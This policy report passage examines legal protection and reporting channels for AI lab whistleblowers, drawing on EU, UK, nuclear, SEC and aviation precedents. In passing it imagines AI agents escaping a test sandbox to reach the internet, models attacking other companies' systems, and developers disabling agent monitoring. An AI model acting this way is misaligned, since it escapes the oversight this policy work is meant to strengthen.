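These rights depend on the national laws that implement them. Koivula and Koch report in a 2025 guide for the Future of Life Institute that every member state had adopted such a law by July of that year. But they cite a 2024 report in which the European Commission found that several countries' laws fell short, including on protection from retaliation. When they wrote, Ireland, where several American AI developers have their European headquarters, had not named an authority to receive reports about AI.

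### Article 87 of the AI Act

A single sentence, Article 87 of the AI Act, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. The article, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, took effect on 2 August 2026.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act shortly before the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. It kept that date and did not postpone the protection in Article 87. It did postpone the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. This delay affects employees only indirectly, because a company cannot breach those duties until they apply.

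The duties on frontier models already apply. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Koivula and Koch give weak cybersecurity as an example of something an employee could safely report. Leopold Aschenbrenner's complaint about OpenAI's security would therefore be a plausible report today if he worked under an EU contract.

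### The AI Office's channel

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower channel on 24 November 2025, according to MLex's *New tool for whistleblowing on EU's AI law has launched, Commission says* (2025). For the first eight months, the Directive did not automatically protect people who used the channel. Pingen (2026) notes in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that they had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless their report also concerned something the Directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

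A report goes through the following steps:

1. The employee writes an account in any official EU language and attaches any supporting documents. Contractors, shareholders and board members can also use the channel. They do not have to give a name.
2. The tool provides a secure inbox. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the employee can use it to follow the report's progress and answer the Office's questions while remaining anonymous.
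3. The Office confirms receipt within seven working days, and within 14 working days it tells the employee whether the matter falls within its powers.
4. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

According to Pingen, the Office encrypts the reports and restricts which of its staff can read them. The Commission does not appear to have said how many people have access, or whether they include technical experts. The Office is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Omnibus entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but sets no number.

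Employees need to choose the right form, because the Office also runs a complaints tool for the general public. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires complainants to identify themselves, and it does not accept complaints about developers' duties for general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An engineer who mistakenly used it to report weak security around a frontier model would have to reveal her identity, and her concern could not be handled through that form.

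If the Office takes up a report, it can demand documents and test the model. It sent its first formal requests to developers in late August 2026. Some covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Whether a whistleblower prompted any of the requests is not public.

The Omnibus also let the Office question staff about AI systems, such as chatbots, that a developer builds on its own model. While inspecting the developer's premises in the EU, officials can ask employees to explain facts or documents and can record their answers. The Office can impose daily penalties on the company to obtain complete answers. This power does not cover the separate duties on the underlying model, and it does not let officials enter offices outside the EU, such as those in San Francisco.

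The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the channel has received or what resulted from them. The Directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly figures, if available, on reports to national authorities, but this duty does not apply to the AI Office.

Koivula and Koch, writing before the Office had its own channel, advised employees to report to a national authority, which could pass the case to Brussels. They expected this route to give the strongest protection. The Directive itself protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national ones. The advice may still be sound in a country whose own law omits that rule, because an employee who suffers retaliation will have to sue in a national court.

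### Reporting to Brussels from California

The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A researcher in San Francisco can therefore report her employer anonymously to the AI Office, which can demand documents from the company and fine it. No American federal agency has comparable powers designed for frontier models.

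An employee on a Californian contract does not gain the Directive's protection against dismissal. According to Koivula and Koch, the working relationship has to be governed by EU law. A worker's citizenship makes no difference, and someone who works outside the EU under an EU contract is protected.

American law gives little protection to an employee who reports to the European AI Office. SB 53's list of recipients for reports of danger omits foreign regulators, and California's general whistleblower law covers breaches of American rules, not of the AI Act. The federal immunity for trade secrets covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials but not foreign ones, so an employer could sue her for sending the Office a secret training method. She would be safer naming the relevant documents and letting the Office demand them.

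She could also report the same facts to California's Attorney General, and SB 53 may protect that report. But if the company then dismissed her, it could argue that it did so because of her unprotected report to Brussels, so her anonymity in the EU channel would still matter.

A colleague at the company's Dublin office would be in a better position, because the Directive covers information about organisations that a person deals with through work. An employee of the Irish subsidiary could therefore report on the American parent. Recovering lost equity may be difficult, since the parent often grants it under American law.

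The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, counts it as a sign of a healthy safety culture when a company does not retaliate against workers who tell authorities about systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and their promise is not limited to European staff. A researcher in California could not sue under the Code, but if her company retaliated against her, the AI Office would have a reason to doubt that the company was following it.

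### The United Kingdom

British law matters to frontier AI mainly because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers in Great Britain who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm. These include crimes, breaches of a legal obligation and danger to anyone's health or safety, even if the danger is not illegal.

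The conditions become stricter as the information moves further from the employer. A worker who tells the employer needs only the reasonable belief just described. A worker who goes straight to an authority should choose a "prescribed person", a body or individual that the government has listed for particular subjects. The worker must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject falls within the prescribed person's listed responsibilities.

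None of the listed bodies appears to have been chosen with frontier AI in mind. The Information Commissioner takes reports about data protection, and Ofcom takes them about communications services. The Health and Safety Executive may be the closest fit, because its responsibilities include dangers to the public arising from people's work. An engineer could argue that this covers training a dangerous model, but the Executive is better known for inspecting factories and building sites. Members of the House of Commons are also listed, but only for subjects that another listed body covers.

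The AI Security Institute has the expertise that these bodies lack. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests frontier models, largely by agreement with their developers. It cannot punish a developer, and it does not appear to be a prescribed person.

A worker who tells the Institute may still be protected, but only under the stricter rules for disclosures to outsiders. The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must show that telling the Institute was reasonable. Unless the matter is exceptionally serious, the worker must normally also have told the employer or a prescribed person first, or have had good reason to fear retaliation or the concealment of evidence. An engineer at DeepMind who had already told her manager would have a good case, because the Institute's staff are civil servants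 who test AI models, but a tribunal would rule on her protection only after she had made the disclosure.

British employees who qualify for protection have it from their first day of work. Compensation for dismissal has no fixed limit, and a contract cannot forbid a protected disclosure. But proving the case is harder than under the Directive, because a dismissed worker wins only if the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal. The Act also lacks the Directive's express immunity from lawsuits over trade secrets and sets no deadline for an authority to reply.

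Recent reform has not addressed AI. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the subjects of protected disclosures from April 2026. Members of the House of Lords argued during the debates for an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but the Act does not create one. Ministers could fix the most obvious problem without a new Act by adding the department that runs the Institute to the list of prescribed persons, which they can do by order. An engineer could then take a warning to the department on the same terms as a report to any other listed authority.

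### Dangers that break no listed rule

Both systems can fail an employee who believes that something legal is dangerous, though for different reasons. In the EU, the employee has to point to a breach. Article 55 makes this easier, because a developer that ignores a serious risk may be breaking its duty to assess and reduce it. An engineer in Paris who thought her company had never properly assessed whether its next model could escape control might have a breach to report.

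Her case would be much weaker if the company did not plan to release the model. The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market (Article 2(8), as reproduced in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws). Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the Directive protects reports about risks that come only from a company's internal use of AI. An employee who had warned beforehand about the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack might have had to argue that it broke some other EU rule, such as one on network security.

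United Kingdom law can protect a report of danger alone, but the danger has to be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), which concerned a suspected breach of a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" to mean that the breach had to be probable, not just possible. If a tribunal applied the same reading to safety, a researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at one in three, as Alex Turner does for an AI takeover, could fail the test. The researcher would do better to report a more probable harm, such as a model that has already attacked other companies' systems in testing and will probably do so again.

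Neither system readily covers judgements like Miles Brundage's objection to OpenAI's approach to safety. The approach broke no specific rule, and he could not have shown that it would probably injure anyone. An employee with the same objection today could raise it with the AI Office or the AI Security Institute, but would have little assurance of protection.

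## How regulators check tips and pay for them

A legally protected employee who sends a report still depends on what the authority does with it. Two American agencies have long experience of handling such reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, accepts almost any safety concern and pays nothing for it. The SEC's whistleblower programme takes reports of possible securities violations and pays some of the people who send them.

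### The steps of a nuclear safety report

The NRC calls such a report an allegation, meaning an unproven claim that something about a regulated activity is improper or inadequate. The claim doesn't have to describe a potential violation, according to training slides from the Organization of Agreement States, a group of state radiation regulators. A worker can therefore report a practice that is legal but seems dangerous.

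The NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024) sets out the agency's procedure for handling tips, such as a power plant electrician's report that her colleagues sign off on safety tests they have not done.

1. Any NRC employee can take her report, and should pass it to a specialist coordinator within five days. Staff ask for her name so that they can come back with questions. They do not accept information "off the record".
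2. A review board normally meets within 30 days. It consists of a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other official, and it decides how serious each concern is, how to check it and by when. If the danger may be immediate, managers can act before the board meets.
3. The electrician receives a letter, also within about 30 days, that restates her concerns. She can then correct anything the NRC has misunderstood.
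4. The NRC checks the claim. It can send inspectors, have its engineers review documents, ask the plant's operator for information, or refer the matter to another agency. If someone may have broken a rule deliberately, the agency's Office of Investigations can take the case.
5. The NRC writes to her again with its findings on each concern. If it has not finished, it normally sends an update at least every 180 days.

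The board should also meet again if a case is still open after six months, and about every four months after that. This makes it harder for officials to forget a difficult report.

The NRC tells people early on how far it can protect their names. Its staff neither confirm nor deny to an operator that someone has made a report, and its inspection reports describe a problem without mentioning that a worker raised it. But the agency may have to reveal a name because of a serious danger, a court order or an investigation into deliberate wrongdoing. If the electrician complains of retaliation, the NRC will give her name to the employer because it can't investigate without doing so.

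Some callers refuse to give a name. The NRC can agree a code phrase with them so that they can show they are the same person if they call again. It also records the caller's number if the phone displays it, and tells the caller so. Telling them is honest, but those who wanted to be anonymous may not call again.

### When the regulator asks the company

The electrician is most at risk when the NRC asks the operator for information. The NRC has good reasons to ask, since the operator is responsible for safety and can quickly reach the people, equipment and records involved. But if the letter is detailed enough to be useful, managers may be able to work out who complained. If only four electricians work on those tests, even a letter that leaves out the electrician's name narrows the search to four people.

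The NRC generally avoids asking the operator if any of these conditions applies:

- the details would expose the person who made the report, and that person has not accepted the risk;
- the operator could use the information to undermine an inspection or investigation;
- the report accuses senior managers, or the people who would receive the request;
- the information came from another government agency that objects to sharing it.

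An immediate and serious danger normally overrides all four. When the operator replies, NRC staff must verify part of the answer themselves, for example by checking that the documents it cites exist. The NRC also expects the operator to explain how it chose the number of people it interviewed and how independent its reviewers were.

Critics think the agency still relies too much on operators. In 2009 the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, asked the NRC to refer as few reports as possible to operators, instead of as many as possible, as its policy then required. It argued that many workers go to the NRC because their company has already ignored them or they fear it. A company that investigates its own management also has a conflict of interest, whereas the NRC can demand documents and sworn testimony. POGO accepted that its proposal would need more staff. Under the current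 policy, which is milder, officials should ask the operator "whenever possible and appropriate".

POGO's main example was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In 2007 the NRC received a warning that guards there were sleeping on duty. According to POGO, the person who reported the problem had suggested a surprise inspection, but the NRC decided against one. The NRC passed the warning to the plant's operator, Exelon, which found no evidence. A guard named Kerry Beal filmed his sleeping colleagues, and a television station broadcast the video.

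An authority can check some reports only if the people involved have no warning. A guard accused of sleeping on duty will stay awake if he expects a visit, and an AI developer accused of switching off its monitoring can switch it back on if it expects questions. In the developer's case, logs would be better evidence than a visit, provided the authority secured them before the company knew what the authority was looking for.

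### What the nuclear numbers show

The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* counts 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. One allegation can contain several concerns. Over five years, the NRC substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of concerns about other uses of nuclear material, such as fuel production and medicine.

A concern can be unsubstantiated without being false, because the NRC may have too little information or may find that the facts are right but there is no real danger. The total also includes reports from the companies, which supplied 48% of the concerns about deliberate wrongdoing in 2024.

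Workers who complain of retaliation have less success. By 30 April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the retaliation concerns it received in 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of the reactor cases that passed an initial screening and then closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew the complaint. In the 2025 financial year, the agency's investigators opened 90 cases of all kinds and closed 98, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026).

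Inspectors can also use the counts to decide where to look. At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, allegations from people on site rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024, when the median for an operating site was 3. One NRC team interviewed 12 people from four departments and concluded that they felt free to raise concerns. But a second review, which covered about 75 people in the operations department, found that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their managers, because of how senior management had behaved.

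The NRC updates its figures monthly in six categories, including reports received, reports still open and reports that led to regulatory action. It leaves out most small companies because their managers could more easily guess who had complained. To make such guesses harder, an AI authority could publish a combined total for all developers.

### Millstone

The NRC already took employees' reports in the 1990s, but that did not prevent a long failure at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. George Galatis, an engineer at its owner, Northeast Utilities, noticed in 1992 that workers routinely moved all the fuel from the oldest reactor into a cooling pool during refuelling, although the plant's safety analysis assumed they would normally move about a third. Workers had also sometimes started moving fuel sooner after shutdown than the rules allowed.

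Galatis pressed his managers for nearly two years before he went to the NRC. Agency staff had known about the practice for years but had not treated it as a violation. Galatis said he was harassed at work for raising the issue. In August 1995 he and a campaign group formally petitioned the NRC to act, and in March 1996 *Time* magazine put his story on its cover.

In 1993 the NRC had already fined the company $100,000 over its treatment of Paul Blanch, another engineer, who had reported problems with safety instruments. The fine evidently did not change how managers treated employees. By the end of March 1996 all three reactors were shut down, and the company needed the NRC's approval to restart them.

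An NRC review that September found that Millstone had not tolerated dissenting views for at least several years. In October 1996 the agency ordered the company to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an independent overseer, subject to the NRC's approval. The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, which interviewed workers, checked how managers dealt with concerns and reported to both the NRC and the company. The NRC allowed one reactor to restart in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never ran again. The agency ended the oversight order in 1999.

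The order worked mainly because the reactors were shut. The company lost far more from years without their electricity than from any fine, so it had a strong reason to satisfy the overseer. No American agency appears to have a comparable power over a frontier developer. The European Commission comes closer because the AI Act lets it require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

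Millstone also shows that technical staff and inspectors are not enough. The NRC had both, but its people had seen the practice that worried Galatis and become used to it. This is a risk for any authority whose experts regularly work with the companies they oversee.

### How the SEC pays for information

The SEC must pay people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The award is between 10% and 30% of the money collected, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Awards come from a fund financed by penalties, which held about $319 million at the end of September 2025. A person can report anonymously through a lawyer but must reveal their identity to the SEC before receiving an award.

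A whistleblower can earn a higher percentage by providing important information, helping investigators or using the company's internal reporting channel first. The SEC can reduce the award if the person took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. In the 2025 financial year it reduced eight awards for delay. If the largest possible award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC normally pays the full 30%.

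The table combines the 2025 report with the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) and a comparison by Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

| | Financial year 2024 | Financial year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tips received | About 25,000 | About 27,000 |
| Tips from the same two people | More than 14,000 | About 12,000 |
| Total awarded | More than $255 million | More than $60 million |
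| People who received awards | 47 | 48 |

Two people sent almost half of the tips the SEC received in 2025. Excluding theirs, the number of tips rose from about 11,000 to about 15,000. The SEC denied awards to 275 people that year and barred five from the programme for frivolous claims. Weak claims are a burden, but an agency can limit the damage.

The fall in awards is harder to interpret. The 2024 total included a single award of about $98 million, but even excluding that award, the total fell by more than half. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) says the current administration has reduced enforcement and given less priority to awards, and suggests closer scrutiny of claims is one reason for the decline. Advocates quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* warn that fewer people will come forward. The 2025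 figures show no such drop, but cases take years, so potential whistleblowers may not yet have reacted.

Even a very useful whistleblower can receive no money. In a 2025 case, a person helped SEC staff understand complicated transactions and identify key witnesses, and saved the staff significant time. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing, because it had not collected any money by the time of its final order.

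The Justice Department started a similar pilot scheme for some crimes in 2024. It pays only for tips about misconduct that the government does not already know about, and a company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint may avoid prosecution. Debevoise points out that this gives both whistleblowers and companies a reason to report first. Companies may dislike that pressure, but a similar scheme for AI could help authorities learn of a hidden incident much sooner.

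### Whether rewards improve detection

The best-known evidence on whether rewards encourage tips comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, and the False Claims Act allows people who expose fraud against the government to receive a share of the money recovered. The gap is consistent with rewards encouraging employees to report fraud, although healthcare may differ from other industries in other ways.

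Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that the SEC programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. They compared companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards with companies already subject to similar state laws. The reduction is indirect evidence about detection, since a company has more reason to avoid fraud if it expects its employees to report it.

Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested whether stronger financial incentives attract weak claims, using differences in how federal courts treated whistleblowers under the False Claims Act. Where the incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. If the incentives had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

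British regulators were more sceptical, and in 2014 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told Parliament that they had found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures. The two later American studies weaken that conclusion, at least for financial misconduct.

Rewards may work less well for people who already feel a moral duty to speak. In survey experiments with more than 2,000 employees, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) found that paying such people could be unnecessary, or even discourage them from reporting. Many safety researchers probably feel this duty. Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose nearly $2 million to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, and nobody had offered him a reward. A payment could also make it easy for a company's lawyers to attack a witness's motives.

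None of these studies tested rewards for warnings about a disaster that has not happened. In fraud cases, the government can share the money it recovers with the person who reported the fraud, but a successful warning about a dangerous model may prevent any damage and leave no fine from which to pay a reward.

### What a reward would be worth at an AI developer

A New York City bill would give whistleblowers a share of the fines imposed on AI companies. Residents who film trucks idling illegally in the city can already receive a quarter of the fine. A short video is enough to prove an idling offence, but a city agency would find it much harder to prove that a developer had misreported a safety test.

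A reward also has to be large enough to matter. At the SEC's highest rate, the reward for a maximum fine under SB 53 would be:

30% × $1,000,000 = $300,000

This reward is 15% of the roughly $2 million in equity that Kokotajlo risked. A $2 million reward would require about $6.7 million in fines, or seven violations at the maximum. Under the SEC's rules, a single maximum fine would earn no reward, because penalties must exceed $1 million.

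The financial case for reporting is somewhat better if the employee might not lose her equity. Suppose she has $2 million in equity and is certain that her report will lead to the maximum fine. Ignoring taxes, legal costs and lost salary, the reward outweighs the expected loss if her chance of losing the equity is below 15%. If the chance of the fine is only 50%, her chance of losing the equity must be below 7.5%.

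| Possible fine | 30% reward | Share of $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation at the maximum | $300,000 | 15% |
| New York's RAISE Act, a repeat violation at the maximum of $3 million | $900,000 | 45% |
| California's maximum fine for retaliation, $10,000 | $3,000 | 0.15% |

None of these laws currently provides for such a reward. The EU does not pay whistleblowers a share of fines either, though 30% of a €15 million fine under the EU AI Act would be a much larger reward, at €4.5 million.

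Higher fines would not help an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no fine to share. A legislature could instead pay for useful information from a separate fund. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, for example, can pay up to £250,000 for information about cartels, and the amount is not a percentage of a fine. For most AI employees, though, a guarantee that they would recover lost equity would probably be worth more than any reward in the table.

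### What California has built

California's Attorney General, who can receive reports under SB 53, runs a whistleblower hotline for employees in every industry. The hotline mainly refers calls to the appropriate authority for review, but for many AI dangers no such authority exists. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law. An engineer could therefore make a legally protected report that the office has no power to act on.

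According to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, the office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert. One expert would help, but would struggle with several reports at once, especially if they concerned different subjects such as biological weapons and model theft. Ganz and Koch also cite an AIWI survey of staff at frontier developers in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not say how many people answered, and both work for organisations that want stronger protection, so the survey is weak evidence of how common this view is.

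California does not appear to have published any counts of employees' reports. SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an annual summary, without names, starting in January 2027. The law also exempts the reports from public records requests, so companies cannot obtain copies that way. The first summary should show whether employees are using the route. It would be more useful if, like the NRC's, it also gave the number of reports the office had checked, substantiated and acted on.

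### What an AI authority would need

Suppose an engineer reports that her company switched off the monitoring of its AI agents during a training run. The authority needs someone who knows which logs would prove this and whether there could be an innocent explanation. It can borrow some specialists from elsewhere in government. NRC regional offices can formally request technical help from headquarters, and a state attorney general could arrange similar help from a government institute that tests models. The specialists would need the technical facts but usually not the engineer's name.

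She also needs a way to contact the authority without using her employer's devices. The EU AI Office's secure inbox is a good example, because officials can question an anonymous source through it. Some details, such as a new training method or a way to steal a model, would be too sensitive for an ordinary secure form. The NRC reminds callers of the rules for sharing classified information and arranges a safer setting if necessary. An AI authority should do the same for secrets that could help an attacker.

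Regulators can use inspections to protect confidentiality as well as to gather evidence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regularly inspects every nuclear power plant, so an operator cannot easily tell which visit followed a worker's report. If an AI authority visited a developer only after receiving a tip, the company could infer from each visit that someone had talked. Routine inspections and regular demands for logs would help conceal that an employee had made a report.

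If regulators had to reply to an employee who sends a tip, she could correct mistakes and decide whether to go elsewhere. The Project On Government Oversight recommended keeping in touch with the source throughout an investigation, because the source may notice that officials have missed something. The reply may sometimes have to be vague. For the most sensitive security concerns, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's final letter repeats the concern but gives no details of what the agency found.

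The hardest requirement to meet is a reporting route that still works if the government does not want to hear the reports. President Donald Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Independent agencies offer only limited protection from political pressure. Trump fired an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and Debevoise reports that the SEC has put less effort into enforcing its ban on agreements that obstruct whistleblowers. The SEC programme has some defences, because Congress made the awards compulsory, a separate fund pays for them, and people can challenge most denials in court. But an award depends on the SEC bringing a case, and no one can force it to do so.

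Employees are safer if they can take the same report to several authorities that do not answer to the same politicians. California's SB 53 protects reports both to federal authorities and to the state's attorney general, who is elected by Californians and does not answer to the president. Ganz and Koch expect some American employees to turn to the EU if the United States offers no expert alternative, but those employees would have little legal protection.

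The Attorney General's independence can also discourage reports. The state is now suing OpenAI, so an OpenAI employee may worry that a report will become evidence and that the company's lawyers will ask the court for the author's name. The office could reduce that fear by separating the staff who receive safety reports from the lawyers on the case, and by telling employees in advance when a court could order it to identify them.

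## Reporting without punishment in aviation

A tip line suits employees reporting someone else's wrongdoing better than those reporting problems they caused themselves, who would be confessing to an authority that can penalise them. Since 1976, American aviation has had a scheme for this second group, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots and other aviation workers report errors and hazards to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator agrees in advance not to penalise most honest mistakes that people report.

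### TWA 514 and the choice of NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots elsewhere, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

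The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency soon decided people would report more freely if NASA received the reports. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so pilots have good reason not to tell it about their own mistakes. NASA has no such powers, and it already employed researchers who studied human error. The FAA agreed to pay for the system, and NASA began running it on 15 April 1976.

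### From report to alert

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom*. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and he thought he had permission to enter restricted airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing serious happened, but the same misunderstanding could cause a collision on another day. A report like his goes through these steps:

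1. The pilot describes the event on a form, almost always online. An identification strip on the form contains the pilot's name and contact details.
2. NASA staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they forward it to the responsible agencies with the name still attached.
3. An analyst studies the report and can contact the pilot with questions. According to NASA, the analysts include retired controllers and mechanics, and both active and retired pilots.
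4. NASA stamps the identification strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as a receipt. It keeps no copy, and deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved.
5. If someone needs to fix a hazard, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to do so. It sends urgent information promptly, but still removes the names first.
6. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter.

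Deleting a pilot's name protects the pilot better than promising to keep it secret, because no court can make NASA hand over a name it no longer has. The FAA says NASA has never breached the confidentiality of the reporting system.

### What the waiver covers

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports or use them to penalise anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. But it may learn of a violation in another way, such as from radar records. The pilot can then produce the receipt. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if all these conditions are met:

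- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the necessary qualifications or competence;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

Pilots cannot use the scheme to excuse deliberate or repeated violations. When the FAA moved to narrow the immunity in 1979, critics told Congress that this would damage safety. Reporting has since grown greatly, which suggests that a limited waiver can be enough to encourage people to report.

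### What the reports have changed

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received 8,846, 53% of them from airline and air taxi pilots. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, 13 of them about airport facilities or procedures. It has issued about 8,150 alerts since 1976, or roughly one for every 280 reports, so most reports are useful mainly as material for research and training.

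NASA says the reports contributed to the development of collision-avoidance equipment and to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight. They also helped change airlines' term for the second pilot from "pilot not flying", which suggested someone with nothing to do, to "pilot monitoring". More recently, the FAA used the reports to study whether 5G phone networks were interfering with the instruments that measure an aircraft's height. These are NASA's own claims about its programme. It does not say how many alerts led to a fix, and it accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

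Voluntary reports also cannot show how often something happens. General Aviation News' *More than 100000 NASA reports expected to be filed in 2023* (2023) put that year's expected total 52% above 2020's. But the pandemic had grounded many flights in 2020, so the increase does not show that flying became more dangerous. Even after adjusting for the number of flights, analysts would not know what share of mistakes people reported, or whether that share had changed.

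Estimating the share of incidents that get reported requires independent evidence. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study which estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Unlike many bird strikes, a misunderstood instruction may leave no physical trace. A reporting scheme for AI would have the same problem, and the developer with the most reports might have the most honest staff or the best monitoring rather than the most incidents.

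### Schemes that involve the employer

An airline can dismiss a pilot even if the FAA imposes no penalty. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) addresses this by making the airline part of the agreement. Pilots report to a programme at their own airline, and a committee from the company, the FAA and usually the union reviews each report. The committee decides whether the report qualifies for protection and chooses any follow-up, such as extra training. If the report qualifies, the FAA takes no enforcement action, and the airline normally agrees not to use it to discipline the pilot. Crimes and deliberate disregard for safety do not qualify.

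The committee can question the pilot and fix a problem at that airline directly, which NASA cannot do. But the programme works only while both the company and the union support it. In 2008 American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed after the two sides failed to agree on new terms, including protection from discipline.

The FAA both employs and regulates most American air traffic controllers. Controllers have a separate programme modelled on ASAP, and the ASRS waiver does not apply to those it covers. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers.

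NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) for American railways, receiving reports as an independent body. Participating railways and unions sign an agreement with the Federal Railroad Administration that protects workers who report qualifying errors from both company discipline and federal penalties. In 2023, after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, the largest freight railways promised to join. Talks then stalled over how far the companies could still discipline workers.

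The UK's Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis Service (CIRAS), which began in the rail industry, offers no waiver. Transport companies pay to be members. A worker tells CIRAS about a concern, such as a shift pattern that leaves drivers exhausted, and CIRAS passes it to the company without the worker's name, then sends the worker the company's answer. This works well for a concern that many workers could have raised, but it gives little protection to a worker reporting a mistake that only they could have made.

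| Scheme | Who receives the report | Does the regulator waive penalties? | Does the employer waive discipline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | Yes, on conditions | No |
| ASAP | The airline, then a joint committee | Yes, for qualifying reports | Normally, under the agreement |
| C3RS | NASA | Yes, for qualifying errors | Yes, at participating railways |
| CIRAS | An independent service funded by member companies | No | No, but it does not learn the name |

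### Whose punishment an AI researcher fears

AI researchers do not need a government licence, and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and the EU fine companies, not individual engineers. Suppose an engineer accidentally leaves a network connection open during a test, and an agent uses it to reach the internet. A government promise not to penalise her would be worth very little, because the government was unlikely to penalise her anyway. Her employer could still dismiss her, and she would then lose her unvested equity.

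Whistleblower laws do not solve this problem, because they can forbid the company to punish her for reporting the mistake but not for making it. The company has a good defence if it can show that it would have dismissed any engineer who left the connection open. An agreement like the one on the railways would protect her better, because the employer gives up the right to discipline staff for certain errors they report.

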